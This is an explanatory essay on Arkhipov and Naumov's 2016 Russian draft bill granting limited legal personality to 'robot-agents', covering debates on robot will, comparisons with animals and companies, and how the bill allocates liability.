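# Vladislav Arkhipov and Viktor Naumov on the will and legal personality of robots

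## What did Arkhipov and Naumov write, and why?

Vladislav Arkhipov and Viktor Naumov are Russian lawyers who in 2016 drafted a bill that would have let some robots hold property and make contracts in their own name. In 2017 they published two articles on the theory behind such legislation. The bill is known as the "Grishin law", after Dmitry Grishin, whose investment company Grishin Robotics commissioned it from the law firm Dentons. It did not become law. Its central idea was legal personality for machines, which is the status of being able to hold rights and duties in one's own name. Human beings and companies have this status, and Arkhipov and Naumov wanted lawyers to discuss whether a robot might have a limited form of it.

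In 2017 Arkhipov and Naumov both taught law at St Petersburg State University and practised at the international law firm Dentons. The biographical notes to Arkhipov and Naumov (2017), *Artificial intelligence and autonomous devices in legal context*, list Arkhipov as an associate professor of the theory and history of state and law whose interests included general jurisprudence, computer games and virtual worlds. Naumov taught state and administrative law, held a research post in information law at the Russian Academy of Sciences, and headed Dentons' Russian practice in intellectual property, information technology and telecommunications.

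### Persons, things and will

Civil law, which covers property, contracts and compensation for harm, distinguishes subjects from objects. A subject holds rights and duties. An object is anything a subject holds rights over, such as a car, a flat or a dog, and Russian law treated robots as objects too. The distinction has not always matched the one between humans and everything else. Poldnikov (2025), in *The Human Scale of Law as the Basis of the Dogmatic Treatment of the Juridical Person*, recalls that Roman jurists classed slaves as things, and that in 1925 Britain's Privy Council recognised a Hindu idol as a juristic entity that could sue and be sued through the human in charge of it.

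Gadzhiev and Voynikanis (2018), in *Could Robot be a Legal Subject?*, start from the Latin word *persona*, an actor's mask. They argue that the "natural person" in law is a mask that lawyers fit to a human being, rather than the human being itself. Whether to fit a mask to something else then depends on the benefits and drawbacks. They acknowledge that a lawyer with a narrower, realist view of law would reject the robot as a legal subject from the start.

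Much of the difficulty with robots lies in the legal concept of will, which means the capacity to form and express an intention to which the law attaches consequences. A contract binds two parties because each has declared that they want it, and a court can undo a contract that someone signed under threat. Fault also depends on will, since blaming people for damage means holding that they intended it, or were careless when they could have acted otherwise. A vending machine doesn't raise this difficulty, because lawyers treat the sale as the owner's act.

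The 2005 United Nations convention on electronic communications in international contracts takes the same approach to software that concludes contracts unattended. As Gadzhiev and Voynikanis explain, its official commentary attributes a computer's operations to the person or company on whose behalf it runs, on the grounds that a machine only carries out its instructions. The commentary also includes a caution that later systems might act autonomously, learn from experience and change their original instructions.

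Lawyers had already had to consider subjects without minds when dealing with companies. A juridical person is an organisation that the law treats as a subject separate from its members. Under Article 48 of the Russian Civil Code, it has its own property, acquires rights and duties in its own name, and can sue and be sued. It cannot want anything in the way its directors can, but on the fiction theory this does not prevent it from being a person in law, because only the legal order makes it one.

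Poldnikov traces the idea to 1245, when Pope Innocent IV declared it impossible to excommunicate a corporation because it was a name in law, with neither soul nor body, though it acted as if it were one person. Historians disagree about whether the Pope and his canon lawyers really held the later theory, but the nineteenth-century German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny certainly did. He held that only the individual human being had legal capacity by nature, and that the juridical person was an artificial subject that lawyers assumed for legal purposes alone. Otto von Gierke later countered that a corporation has a real collective will, which the law merely recognises. In the 1930s, Hans Kelsen dropped will from the theory and treated the human "natural person" as a legal construct of the same sort as the company, a set of norms under a single name.

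The choice matters for anyone drafting a law on robots. Gierke's view would require somebody to find a will in the machine, whereas the fiction theory lets a legislature create a subject that has no will of its own. Arkhipov and Naumov write that they gave the fiction theory "methodological attention" while working on the bill, and they quote a description of juridical persons as a "phenomenon created by the legal order". That is a modest use of the theory, and probably about as much as it can support. Savigny introduced the fiction to keep human beings at the centre of the law, and the companies of his day had people behind them. A legislature that accepts the theory can make a robot a legal person, but it still needs a reason to do so.

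### The bill and the two articles

Dentons had already written one document to start a debate. In June 2016 the firm announced an "open concept" of the law of the Internet of Things, meaning everyday devices that exchange data over networks (Dentons 2016). It wrote the concept with the software association RUSSOFT to draw attention to the problems of regulating the field. Arkhipov and Naumov published the concept with two co-authors that year in the law journal *Informatsionnoe pravo*.

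The robotics bill followed in December 2016. Grishin, who also chaired the internet company Mail.ru Group, presented it to the public himself. In *Legal aspects in the legislation of robotics*, Kremlyov and Vimyatnina cite a 17 December news report as the source for his comparison of robots with animals and with legal entities.

The first of the two articles came out five months later, in the May 2017 issue of the Russian law journal *Zakon*, on pages 157 to 170. Its English title is *On Certain Issues of Theoretic Grounds for Development of Robotics Legislation*, and the subtitle names will and legal personality as its subjects. Both articles set out the theory behind a bill that Arkhipov and Naumov had already drafted. They report having the fiction theory in view while drafting, so the theory may not have been an afterthought. Still, they were probably defending the bill's design as well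 as exploring a question.

The other article appeared later in 2017, in issue 6(55) of *SPIIRAS Proceedings*, a computer science journal. Arkhipov and Naumov explain who commissioned the bill and why, survey the gaps in Russian regulation and print the entire draft. They end with a four-stage plan. The state would first settle a strategy for robotics. Parliament would then pass a framework law, "On Robotics in the Russian Federation", followed by amendments to the codes and the laws on particular sectors. Finally, ministries would revise their own rules.

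The draft they print is a set of amendments to the Civil Code, so it belongs to the third stage of their plan. They explain that they chose this simplified form deliberately and intended to follow the discussion with a special law on robotics and a wider package. The article's summary of the bill includes a classification of robots by field of use and rules on who may access a robot's information systems, but the printed text contains neither. Those items probably belonged to the separate law, which Arkhipov and Naumov were still drafting.

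### Why legislate early

Arkhipov and Naumov's main argument for starting so soon was that technology develops along something like an exponential curve, while a new branch of legislation needs slow, deliberate work and debate across several disciplines. Legislators were late to regulate cars and aviation. Arkhipov and Naumov think that if legislators wait until robots cause problems on a mass scale, it will be too late to regulate anything.

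They offer two signs that the time for systematic rules is near: the prospect of such mass use, and the spread of autonomous devices beyond closed, specialised settings. A sophisticated computer-controlled machine tool hardly differs in principle from a robot, but it stays in a factory, where legal rules and physical barriers separate it from the public. A delivery drone operates outside such settings and may cross several jurisdictions on one trip.

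The car is an awkward example for such a strong claim, because states did regulate traffic, though late. The internet is a better example. Russians had been using it on a mass scale for more than fifteen years, and its rules were what Arkhipov and Naumov call "patch norms" rather than a balanced system. Naumov (2018) illustrated the point in a set of lecture slides, *Challenges to Law in the Age of the Digital Economy*, with the federal law on information. In 2006 the law defined the "holder of information" and the "operator of an information system". Legislators added the website owner and the hosting provider in 2012, the blogger in 2014, the search engine operator in 2015 and the news aggregator in 2016, but never arranged the terms in a single hierarchy.

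Regulation of robotics in Russia seemed to be starting the same way, with amendments to the Air Code for drones and a technical standard on terminology. But Arkhipov and Naumov saw one advantage in coming after the internet, because lawyers had already worked through the hardest early questions about the relationship between law and technology.

Arkhipov and Naumov also pointed to fatal accidents. In 2015 a robotic arm killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany, and the following year a crash killed the driver of a Tesla running on Autopilot. They took such cases as evidence that someone had to answer for what a robot did or failed to do, and that the laws for this did not exist.

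That overstates the matter, at least for Russia. Russian civil law makes the holder of a "source of increased danger", such as a car, liable for harm even without fault, and Gadzhiev and Voynikanis trace the rule to the Civil Code of 1922. The Volkswagen arm also worked in the kind of closed industrial setting that Arkhipov and Naumov consider less urgent. The Tesla case is more relevant because it raises the question of how to divide liability between a machine's holder and its maker once the machine determines its own actions. Gadzhiev and Voynikanis count two fatal Tesla crashes in 2016, one in the United States and one in China, and note that the company avoided liability in both.

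### A draft for discussion

Arkhipov and Naumov call the text an attempt to formulate a starting point for scholarly and practical debate, and say they are not suggesting that legislators could use it directly in that form. Gadzhiev and Voynikanis also read it this way, as an own-initiative bill by Dentons whose final aim was an expert discussion and not a change in the law. In a September 2017 press release, Dentons (2017) still described the document as a concept that had started a discussion.

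Arkhipov and Naumov were more cautious still about personality itself. They wrote that the question was quite probably "not yet so pressing in practice", but that it deserved attention so that theory could develop before the need arose, and that some aspects of it might already have practical uses. They even left open whether it makes sense to give limited legal personality to robot-agents, the bill's term for robots meant to take part in civil commerce. This is strange, because the first chapter of the draft does exactly that. It is easier to understand if the purpose of the draft was to give other lawyers something definite to argue with.

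Dentons's client was a private investment company, and the Russian government had no plan to enact the bill early the next year. Some of the trade press got this wrong. The Lawyer Mag's *Global giant ponders role of Russian robots* reported that Dentons was helping a government draft regulations, and that the Russian government aimed to enact them early the next year. The article also reported that the document was mainly meant to start a discussion and had been sent to scientific and academic institutions for comment.

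In February 2017, Vyacheslav Volodin, the speaker of the Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, gave the closest thing to an official timetable. He thought laws on relations between robots and humans could arrive as early as 2022, according to East-West Digital News' *From EU to Russia, lawmakers call for robot legislation*. He was speaking of robot legislation in general, and he invited students and professors to help write it.

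## Can a robot have a will, and is it more like an animal or a company?

In the *Zakon* article, Arkhipov and Naumov start their discussion of will from how a robot looks to the people who deal with it. They claim that, seen from outside, the dynamics of a robot's algorithm "coincides with the process of forming the legal will of a human" (quoted in Amelin, Channov and colleagues, *Transformation of Legal Personality*, 2022). The claim covers only robots that can set their own goals.

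Suppose a wholesaler receives an order for forty tyres. The buyer may be a garage owner who noticed that stock was low, compared prices and made a decision, or a machine whose software did the same. The wholesaler sees only the order and wants it to be binding either way. Courts also rely largely on what the parties declared, since they can't observe anyone's thoughts. To this extent, the software's process is comparable to a human will, and the comparison doesn't require the machine to be conscious.

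It works less well when a court has to look behind the declaration. A person who signs a contract under threat does so against their wishes. If a hacker alters a robot's software to make it place an order, the alteration doesn't override any underlying wish. Amelin and colleagues accept something like this, writing that a robot has no potential conflict between desire and will, so its will, its intention and the purpose of its action are the same thing.

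Arkhipov and Naumov did not think that robots already had wills in the ordinary sense. In their *SPIIRAS Proceedings* article, they leave it to legal scholars to determine when people will be able to create autonomous systems with will and reason, which for now appear mainly in science fiction. Under the bill, a robot would have become a robot-agent once its maker had registered the model and its owner had made a public announcement. Neither step tested whether the robot had a will.

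### Free will as a condition

Elena Ponomareva, a legal theorist at Tyumen State University, thinks that only something with a will can be a subject of law. In *Legal Personality of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she defines legal will as what turns an inner aspiration into a legally significant action. She takes from Kant the idea that only a rational being can act on its understanding of laws, while everything else in nature merely follows them. In her view, AI has no free will separate from that of its developer, owner or user, and so has no legal interests of its own.

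Will is one of five features in Ponomareva's model of a legal subject. The others are the ability to exercise rights and duties independently, the ability to bear legal responsibility, separateness (of property and, for collective subjects, of organisation), and a legal identity such as a name or a registration. An entity must have all five to qualify, and she thinks AI has none of them.

Part of her argument is circular. She argues, for example, that AI cannot hold two of the property rights in the Civil Code because it is not on the Code's list of who can hold them. An amendment could change that list, and the Grishin law was a set of amendments. Channov (2022), in *Robot (Artificial Intelligence System) as a Subject (Quasi-Subject) of Law*, avoids the problem by dividing the usual features of a subject into two groups. A legislature can give almost anything separate property, registration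 or liability, but it can only recognise whether a will is present. Channov therefore uses will to distinguish a full subject from a quasi-subject, the Russian term for something the law treats as a subject only in some respects.

Whether a robot has a will depends on what the word means, and Channov finds two meanings in the literature. Most scholars tie will to self-awareness, which in his view no existing system had. Others define it as the ability to set a goal and reach it by overcoming obstacles, which he thinks many systems already had. The second meaning is close to Arkhipov and Naumov's external point of view, but it is very easy to satisfy. A chess program, for example, pursues intermediate goals against an opponent who is trying to stop it, but few lawyers would want to make it a party to a contract for that reason.

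"Autonomy" causes a similar problem. Russian has two words for it, *avtonomiya*, which a person has, and *avtonomnost*, which an AI system has. Uvarkin (2026) contrasts them in the title of an article on why the law will not recognise "systems of algorithmic computation" as subjects. The autonomy that Channov ascribes to machines is the second kind, the ability to perform the functions people created them for, for some time and without human involvement. A robotic lawnmower can do that, but it doesn't follow that it chooses its own ends, which is roughly what philosophers since Kant have meant by a person's autonomy.

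Historical cases also count against using will as the test. Channov points out that the slaves whom Roman jurists classed as things plainly had wills of their own. Gadzhiev and Voynikanis add the *sannyasi*, a Hindu ascetic who loses all legal capacity by renouncing the world. So having a will has not always been enough, and it has not always been necessary either. Gadzhiev and Voynikanis mention the estate of a dead person that has no heir yet, which the nineteenth-century German jurist Bernhard Windscheid counted as a possible holder of rights and duties. They also mention ships, which the maritime law of some countries treated as persons in the early twentieth century. In 1928 the American jurist Bryant Smith explained that making a ship a person does not change the ship's behaviour but gives the law an effective way of controlling the owner and other people.

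Ponomareva answers such cases by arguing that legislatures often protect something they value by giving it rights, even when it lacks the features of a subject. A ship or an idol would then be a quasi-subject. This reconciles the theory with them, but it may not settle the practical question, because a quasi-subject could perhaps still own property and pay damages. In her 2019 thesis, which Amelin and colleagues quote, Ponomareva held that quasi-subjects can in principle have only rights. Channov replied that she drew this conclusion from nations, families and workforces, for which rights are what matters, whereas with robots the pressing need is for duties. He saw no clear advantage in making robots full subjects rather than quasi-subjects, and concluded that doing so was premature.

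### Emotions and guilt

Amelin and colleagues report that, on the first page of the *Zakon* article, Arkhipov and Naumov also make a claim that seems to point the opposite way: emotions are an indispensable sign of legal personality in anything capable of autonomous action. By emotions they mean "the ability to experience interdependent and mutually determined rights and obligations", which is much narrower than the usual sense that includes joy and fear. When one friend lends another money, the borrower feels bound to repay it, the lender feels entitled to have it back, and each understands that the two feelings go together. A dog that has learned not to steal food from the table may fear a scolding, but it probably doesn't understand that the food belongs to someone.

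The definition resembles the psychological theory of Leon Petrażycki, who taught law in St Petersburg in the early twentieth century and located law in people's emotions. In his theory, a moral emotion is only a sense of duty, while a legal emotion is a sense of a duty that another party can claim. Arkhipov and Naumov's *SPIIRAS Proceedings* article similarly describes legal norms as entitling one side and binding the other. But it does not name Petrażycki, and neither do Amelin and colleagues when they report the criterion, so the connection is only a guess.

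Petrażycki's theory would in any case do little to exclude robots from being legal subjects. In *The Subject of Law in the Digital Age*, Sergey Arkhipov (2023), a critic of robot personality who shares Vladislav Arkhipov's surname, recalls that Petrażycki was prepared to treat a child's doll, the wind or a wood goblin as a legal subject. He could do so because his theory required the emotion only in the person who ascribed the right, whereas the criterion in the *Zakon* article seems to require it in the robot.

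On a strict reading, no robot covered by the bill would have qualified, and neither would any company, since companies don't experience anything. Arkhipov and Naumov may have meant the criterion as a condition for full personality, leaving room for a limited status created by law alone. This would fit their caution elsewhere, but it is an interpretation. Amelin and colleagues list the emotions criterion from the *Zakon* article alongside arguments against robot personality, and later cite the same article among works that favour making robots answer for their own actions.

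Ponomareva rejects criteria of this kind. In her view, lawyers who ask whether AI has consciousness, a soul or feelings neglect their own subject and try to solve a legal problem with the methods of other sciences. Nobody has ever required a state or a company to have reason or self-awareness. This is hard to reconcile with her 2019 thesis, in which she gave robots' lack of a "sense of guilt" as one reason they could not bear responsibility. The 2023 version of the objection is better. To find guilt, a court has to establish the wrongdoer's attitude to the act, which it cannot do with something unable to form one.

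The objection is weak in civil law, the only kind the Grishin law dealt with, because the holder of a car is already liable without fault. It has much more force in criminal law, where punishment is supposed to work on the offender's mind.

In a longer reply, Amelin and colleagues propose examining a robot's goals instead of its mind. A court would establish what result the robot predicted, why it had set that result as a target, and what logic connected the action to it. The court would then compare the prediction with what happened and look for the cause of any difference. If the robot had acted on incomplete data, the court would also ask whether it could have detected the error and whether other people had contributed to it. To prevent a repeat, a specialised court or committee would decide whether retraining was enough or whether the whole series of robots had to be taken out of use.

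This works for ordinary programs and for AI whose decisions people can trace. Amelin and colleagues concede that it fails for deep neural networks, whose reasoning nobody may be able to reconstruct. For these networks, they propose that the law presume the robot intended whatever actually happened and hold it fully responsible. But a presumption that applies regardless of the facts is in effect strict liability, which a legislature could impose on the robot's holder without addressing the robot's will.

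### The comparison with animals

Grishin's comparisons with animals and with legal entities appear in separate parts of the bill. An animal acts on its own, often unpredictably, and sometimes causes harm that nobody intended, but it is still property. Under Article 137 of the Russian Civil Code, the general rules on property apply to animals unless a statute or other legal act provides otherwise. The bill would have added a nearly identical rule for robots in a new Article 138, applying the general rules on property to them unless the Code, a statute or another legal act provided otherwise.

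Both articles then add a prohibition. Article 137 protects animals by forbidding people to treat them with cruelty contrary to the principles of humanity. Draft Article 138 instead protects people from robots, by forbidding anyone who builds, services or operates civilian robots to include anything in them knowingly designed to harm a human being or to break Russian law in some other way.

The comparison with animals supports treating an ordinary robot as property even though it acts without full human control, because the law has long dealt with property of that kind. It offers little help with robot-agents, since animals do not make contracts. Animals also have no manufacturer who chose their functions, wrote their software and might be the right person to pay when something goes wrong.

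Gadzhiev and Voynikanis use animals differently, to argue that personality has no direct link with human qualities and that a legislature can grant it for one purpose and only in some legal relationships. They are answering a warning in a 2016 study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee that personality for a lifeless machine would blur the line between human and machine and might bring rights to life and dignity. They ask whether partial personality for animals would also undermine Europe's humanist foundations.

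The second half of that claim is convincing, and a company is a good example of it. The animal cases support the first half less well. Gadzhiev and Voynikanis cite New Zealand, which amended its animal welfare law in 2015 to recognise that animals have feelings. They also cite Canada, where the Ministry of Justice asked in 1998 whether criminal law should still treat animals primarily as property, and where at least eight later bills failed. New Zealand went further because of a quality that animals share with people. Gadzhiev and Voynikanis say explicitly that they do not regard robots as feeling beings, so that reason does not apply to robots.

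Channov nevertheless puts robots closer to animals than to companies, because a company's will is a projection of other persons' wills, while the question of whether a robot or an animal has a will is about the robot or animal itself. He notes that if animals became legal subjects with a right to protection from cruelty, robots might be able to claim the same right, which supporters of robot personality may not want. He doesn't think being a legal subject has to bring such rights, since companies are legal subjects and legal doctrine gives them no list of inalienable rights.

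### The comparison with companies

Arkhipov and Naumov modelled robot-agents on companies. As Ponomareva noticed, draft Article 127.1 repeats Article 48's definition of a juridical person almost word for word, including the rule that it answers for its obligations with its own property. But the draft replaces "organisation" with a robot intended, by its owner's decision and its own design, to take part in civil commerce. It also limits a robot-agent's participation in civil proceedings to cases established by law.

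Sergey Arkhipov's objection concerns the word "organisation". He argues that an organisation is traditionally a group of people pursuing a common aim, so a company has a human "substrate" that no technical device has. He follows the pre-revolutionary jurist Iosif Pokrovsky, who thought that people create a juridical person by giving it some of their own legal qualities. A lawyer who sets up a firm transfers skills, reputation, clients and connections to it, as well as money. The firm's clients are still dealing with a human personality, which has taken on a separate legal form.

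According to Ponomareva, Vladislav Arkhipov took a different view, that a juridical person is simply property the law has recognised as a person, so it is logical to do the same with a robot. Windscheid's classification gives this some support, because it includes as juridical persons not only associations of people and institutions but also masses of property, such as an estate without an heir. Pokrovsky's account may not exclude robots either, since an owner who gives a robot-agent property, sets it a task and announces publicly that it is in operation has arguably passed something on to it.

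Sergey Arkhipov also objects that if personality is a fiction, it could be given to a doll as easily as to a robot. This is true, but it doesn't settle why personality should be granted. For Gadzhiev and Voynikanis, the main reason would be to allocate responsibility more efficiently. A doll fails that test because nobody gains anything from making it a person. A robot that trades might pass, but someone would have to show that making it a person would improve how responsibility is allocated.

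The more serious difficulty is how a company comes to have a will. According to Ponomareva, a company's organs form its will, which then belongs to the company rather than to the organs or the members. If a company buys a warehouse, a director or a meeting decided to buy it. Draft Article 127.5 is meant to supply the organ that a robot lacks. Whoever manages the robot-agent does so by changing the parameters of its software, database or information system. The rules on a company's highest governing body may apply to that person's actions by analogy, as far as the nature of the relationship allows.

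The analogy with a company works for a simple machine. A holder who programs a robot to reorder tyres whenever stock falls below twenty has made a decision much as a board does when it adopts a purchasing policy. Gadzhiev and Voynikanis thought the drafters had only such cases in mind, fairly simple programs of a sort that businesses had used for decades, but the text of the bill doesn't support this reading. It excludes software that is not part of a separate physical device and defines a robot as a device that can determine its own actions and assess their consequences without full human control.

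Suppose instead that the robot has learned from its own trading and orders four thousand tyres because of a pattern in the data that no person had noticed. Neither the holder, who set some parameters, nor the manufacturer chose this purchase. A company's employees can also surprise its board, but then an employee made the decision, whereas here there may be no person who did. As the robot determines more of its own conduct, the manager in draft Article 127.5 resembles a governing body less. Arkhipov and Naumov asked about legal personality because of robots like this.

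## What legal status did they propose for a "robot-agent"?

Under the bill, most robots would have stayed property. A robot would have gained limited legal personality only if its manufacturer and owner both chose this, and only for kinds of business that the government had approved. Arkhipov and Naumov call a robot that stays property "just a robot" and one with this "special legal personality" a robot-agent. Mikhaleva and Shubina (2019), in *Challenges and Prospects of the Legal Regulation of Robotics*, cite their *Zakon* article for the idea of applying some of the rules on juridical persons to robots by analogy.

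This gradual approach lets a legislature avoid deciding what robots are in general. It can give the new status to a few models in one trade, such as parcel delivery, and leave every other machine under ordinary property rules. If the experiment goes badly, the state can remove a model from the register, and the owners are then responsible for what their robots do.

The four-stage plan for legislation is also gradual. The state's strategy comes first because the country's priorities and technical capabilities affect what needs regulating. The framework law would then classify robots, set out the rights and duties of manufacturers, sellers, holders and users, and specify when a model needs registration and when a robot counts as a source of increased danger. Later amendments would change laws ranging from the Criminal Code to those on consumer protection, road safety and health care. Finally,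 ministries would revise their rules, a step Arkhipov and Naumov consider extremely important because these rules set the procedures that people actually follow.

Their bill leaves much to a framework law that did not exist, including how the register works, what the owner's declaration must contain and when a robot-agent's legal capacity ends. A temporary clause fills the most urgent gaps by defining a robot and naming the federal government as the responsible authority, but probably nobody could have used the new status on the day the bill took effect.

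### Which robots could qualify

The bill defines a robot as a device that determines its own actions and assesses their consequences, but engineers use a different definition. The Russian technical standard that Mikhaleva and Shubina quote requires a mechanism programmable in two or more axes, with some autonomy, that moves within its working environment and performs its intended tasks. A factory arm that repeats the same weld might meet that standard, but under the bill it would probably be ordinary equipment because it doesn't assess the consequences of its actions.

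The bill also excludes software that isn't part of a separate physical device, so a program that trades shares from a server could not be a robot-agent, while similar software inside a warehouse robot could.

Laptev (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Liability for its Work*, gives a reason for requiring a body. He argues that an AI without one lacks the separate property and the ability to pay that a legal subject needs, and he doesn't expect this to change before the twenty-second century. This reason isn't very strong, because a company has no body either, and a robot-agent's property could be money in a bank account. Requiring a body also excludes the systems with the most obvious use for the status. Anisimov (2026), in *Legal personality of robots*, sets out the case for letting AI do business in its own name, and his examples include trading agents on an exchange and smart contracts,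 which are agreements that software carries out automatically.

For robots that qualify, registering the model is voluntary. Until the manufacturer has registered the model and the owner has made the public declaration, the robot's actions count as its holder's.

Registering models instead of individual machines saves work, but it doesn't help someone about to sign a contract with a particular robot. The register would show that the model qualifies, but not necessarily whether the robot's owner had made the declaration or how much property the robot had. The bill sets no minimum amount of property.

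A robot-agent could also do business only in activities the government had listed. The government could restrict it further within each activity, or impose other requirements on robot-agents, their owners and their holders. The bill itself does not require insurance or a minimum sum of money, but presumably the government could.

### Who controls and represents the robot

A holder can be a person, a company or another robot-agent, and can own the robot, lease it or use it on some other lawful basis. The owner and holder must put their contract in writing and register it with the state. Without such a contract, the owner counts as the holder. If a technical failure makes it impossible to tell who owns or holds a robot, the last person or company known for certain to have had that role is treated as still having it. Arkhipov and Naumov evidently foresaw chains of robots holding other robots,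 and wanted a person or company at the end of each chain.

The holder normally manages the robot-agent's settings and can bring in other people to help, but remains responsible for them. Owners and holders may not alter the registered model, and if they do, they must suspend the robot until the register reflects the change. This suits a machine whose functions stay as the manufacturer designed them, but the bill has no rule for a robot that learns and might acquire new abilities without anyone altering it.

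Industry bodies could also write codes of conduct binding on owners, holders and robot-agents. The bill allows these codes to be enforced by changing a robot's settings, which is not possible with a company.

In everyday business, a robot-agent looks after its own interests as far as its design allows. It must also have an emergency alert that customers can trigger when there is a legal conflict the robot can't resolve. For example, if a delivery robot's records show a completed delivery but the customer never received the parcel, the customer could trigger the alert. This suspends their dealings with the robot until a human or corporate owner or holder steps in. But the bill sets no deadline for stepping in, and customers who use the alert without good reason have to pay for the resulting losses, which could put people off using it.

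Only a person or company that owns the robot-agent can represent it before a court, the police or any other body that requires a human being to take part. This doesn't fit well with the rules on holders. A company that leases the robot-agent and uses it every day couldn't represent it, and nobody could represent a robot-agent owned by another robot-agent.

A robot-agent can also act as a representative, so that its contracts bind its owner or holder. This requires a public declaration and an electronically signed entry in the robot's information system. The owner or holder must also let the other party check the robot's authority before making a contract. Without the declaration and the entry, the robot acts on its own behalf.

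Russian law has a similar general rule for people. An agent who makes a contract for someone else without authority normally becomes a party to it, so the other side can at least pursue the agent. With a robot-agent, the owner might benefit from carelessness, because one who forgets to sign the entry could end up owing less than one who remembers.

### Who pays when something goes wrong

Under draft Article 127.3(1), the owner and holder of a robot-agent are liable for its actions only up to the value of the property they have put at its disposal. In a hypothetical case, a shop owns a delivery robot of a registered model, has made the public declaration and has given the robot property worth 500,000 roubles. The robot rents space in a parcel depot in its own name and ends up owing 800,000 roubles. On a plain reading, the depot gets 500,000 and the other 300,000 goes unpaid, however rich the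 shop is.

If the manufacturer had never registered the model, or the shop had not yet made its declaration, the contract would count as the shop's own and the shop would owe the full 800,000 roubles. The declaration therefore saves it 300,000 roubles. The shop could still lose this protection, because an owner becomes liable for the robot's actions if the model later leaves the register, and the bill sets no limit on liability in that case.

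Now suppose the robot hits a pedestrian, who suffers losses of two million roubles. When liability arises from the robot's nature as property, draft Article 127.3(2) makes the holder liable under Article 1079, the existing rule on sources of increased danger. The 500,000 limit doesn't apply, so the shop owes the full two million.

The bill would also have amended Article 1079 to define when a robot counts as a source of increased danger. A robot would qualify if its design or settings made harm more likely because people couldn't fully control it. This test is close to the Supreme Court's general definition from 2010. Laptev thinks intelligent robots obviously meet that definition already. Mikhaleva and Shubina are less sure about robots in general, but they think robot-agents clearly meet it. They also report an objection that a subject of law cannot be a dangerous thing as well. The bill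 avoids this problem by treating most robot-agents as property for the purposes of Article 1079.

Treating the depot and the pedestrian differently makes sense because the depot chose to deal with the robot and could have asked for payment in advance or a guarantee from the shop, whereas the pedestrian had no chance to negotiate. Laptev also approves of treating a robot as a subject in some cases and an object in others, though he thinks lawyers still have to work out criteria for telling the cases apart.

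Some cases would be hard to classify. The amended Article 1079 would not apply where a robot-agent acts as a legal subject and makes contracts in its own name. If the robot runs over a customer's foot while delivering something the customer ordered from it, the shop might argue that the injury fell under a contract and that the limit applies, although a passer-by with the same injury could recover full damages.

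Liability shifts to the developer, manufacturer or maintenance firm if the owner or holder proves that it arose from that firm's actions. The firm then has to pay even if it wasn't at fault. If a faulty update made the robot drive too fast, for example, the shop would have to pay the pedestrian unless it could prove that the update was the cause.

This at least settles who bears the loss when nobody can find the cause. Gadzhiev and Voynikanis give the example of a drone that learns and injures someone. The manufacturer should pay if the software was defective, and the owner should pay if they trained the drone badly. But a machine that learns is never fully predictable, so it may be extremely hard to connect the injury to anything either of them did.

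### Are the liability rules consistent?

Laptev objects that the bill is inconsistent about who is liable. Draft Article 127.1 gives the robot-agent separate property and makes it answer for its obligations with that property, which implies that the robot itself is liable. But draft Article 127.3 makes the owner and holder liable for the robot's actions.

The two may be compatible if "separate" property need not belong to the robot. Russian state enterprises, for instance, operate with property that the state still owns, and pay their debts out of it. If robot-agents worked the same way, both articles would refer to the same 500,000 roubles. It would still be unclear whether the depot could also seize the robot. Laptev counts a robot's own value as part of its property, but the shop owns the machine, and it would be strange to say that the shop had put the robot at the robot's own disposal.

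Another problem with the rule on developers is that it covers injuries under Article 1079 as well as contracts. This gives the holder of a robot-agent a defence that the holder of a car doesn't have, since a driver can't tell an injured pedestrian to sue the carmaker instead. If the developer is abroad or bankrupt, someone hit by a robot-agent could be worse off than someone hit by a car. Laptev's own proposal for the near future keeps the holder liable and adds the maker as a second responsible party, by analogy with the rules on defective products.

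The rule also requires only that the liability arose from the developer's actions, not that the robot was defective. In a sense, everything a robot does results from how somebody designed it. In the depot example, the shop might prove that the software had miscalculated how much space to rent. The developer would then owe money under a contract it never made, and the 500,000 limit wouldn't obviously protect it, so the depot could recover more than if the software had worked properly.

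Letting robot-agents hold other robot-agents creates a more serious gap. Suppose the shop leases its delivery robot to a second robot-agent, which it also owns and has given only 100,000 roubles. The second robot is now the holder, so if the delivery robot injures a pedestrian, the second robot is liable regardless of fault. But it has only 100,000 roubles to pay with, and the shop answers for it only up to that amount. The shop seems to have turned unlimited liability for injuries into limited liability. The government could forbid this through its power to set conditions, but the bill itself does not.

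### What would the status add?

Anisimov warns that people could hide behind a robot's legal personality and leave their victims with a "digital scapegoat" that has no assets. People can already do something similar with companies. The shop could set up a subsidiary to own the robot, and normally wouldn't be liable for the subsidiary's debts. But company law also has a public register of individual companies, insolvency procedures, and rules against taking out a company's assets before its creditors are paid. The bill provides none of these for robot-agents, and nothing in it would clearly stop the shop from taking back the 500,000 roubles the day before the rent was due.

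Laptev considers two ways of filling such gaps in a future law on robots as subjects. The first is bankruptcy for robots, with a temporary ban on doing business, an option he thinks doubtful but possible. The second is to make the creator pay whatever the robot can't, unless the robot's behaviour went beyond anything the creator could reasonably have foreseen. The second option might get the depot its missing 300,000 roubles, but it seems hard on a developer whose product worked as intended.

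The main advantage over a company is probably convenience. A business with a hundred robots could keep each one's debts separate without setting up a hundred subsidiaries. This might be useful, but in their *SPIIRAS Proceedings* article Arkhipov and Naumov don't describe a business that needed it.

Ordinary agency would protect the depot better. Laptev notes that the name "robot-agent" suggests an agency contract, in which an agent acts on someone else's instructions and at their expense. He doubts that a robot has any interests beyond "operational" or "technical" ones, and infers from its purpose that its contracts bind the person it works for. The depot could then claim all 800,000 roubles from the shop. He allows that a robot could instead make contracts in its own name and be bound by them. But he warns against basing legal personality on agency, because a status that exists only in connection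 with somebody else may not be personality.

Insurance is a better comparison for accidents. According to Anisimov, supporters of robot personality propose giving each robot an insurance fund, so that victims can sue the robot without first working out who was at fault. But the insurance pays the victim, and it could do that just as well if the robot's holder owned the policy. Anisimov would keep robots as property, require insurance for dangerous ones and presume that the manufacturer is at fault.

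Gadzhiev and Voynikanis also mention solving the problem through either compulsory registration and insurance or making whoever is in charge of the robot pay. They take a further reason for holding robots themselves liable from the legal theorists Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who argue that it would make the law's treatment of artificial agents more coherent as well as compensate victims. This may be true, but it would do little to help a creditor if the robot had run out of money.

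Ivanova, Arzhilovskiy and Kalashnikov (2025), in *Defining ‘robotics’ for legal responsibility*, adopt a test from Gadzhiev and Voynikanis, under which making a robot a legal subject makes sense if doing so distributes responsibility better and the robot can pay for the harm it causes. The bill doesn't do well on this test. Arkhipov and Naumov had cited fatal accidents as a reason to legislate, but for accidents the bill mostly relies on the existing Article 1079. The new status matters most for contracts, where it limits what the owner has to pay.

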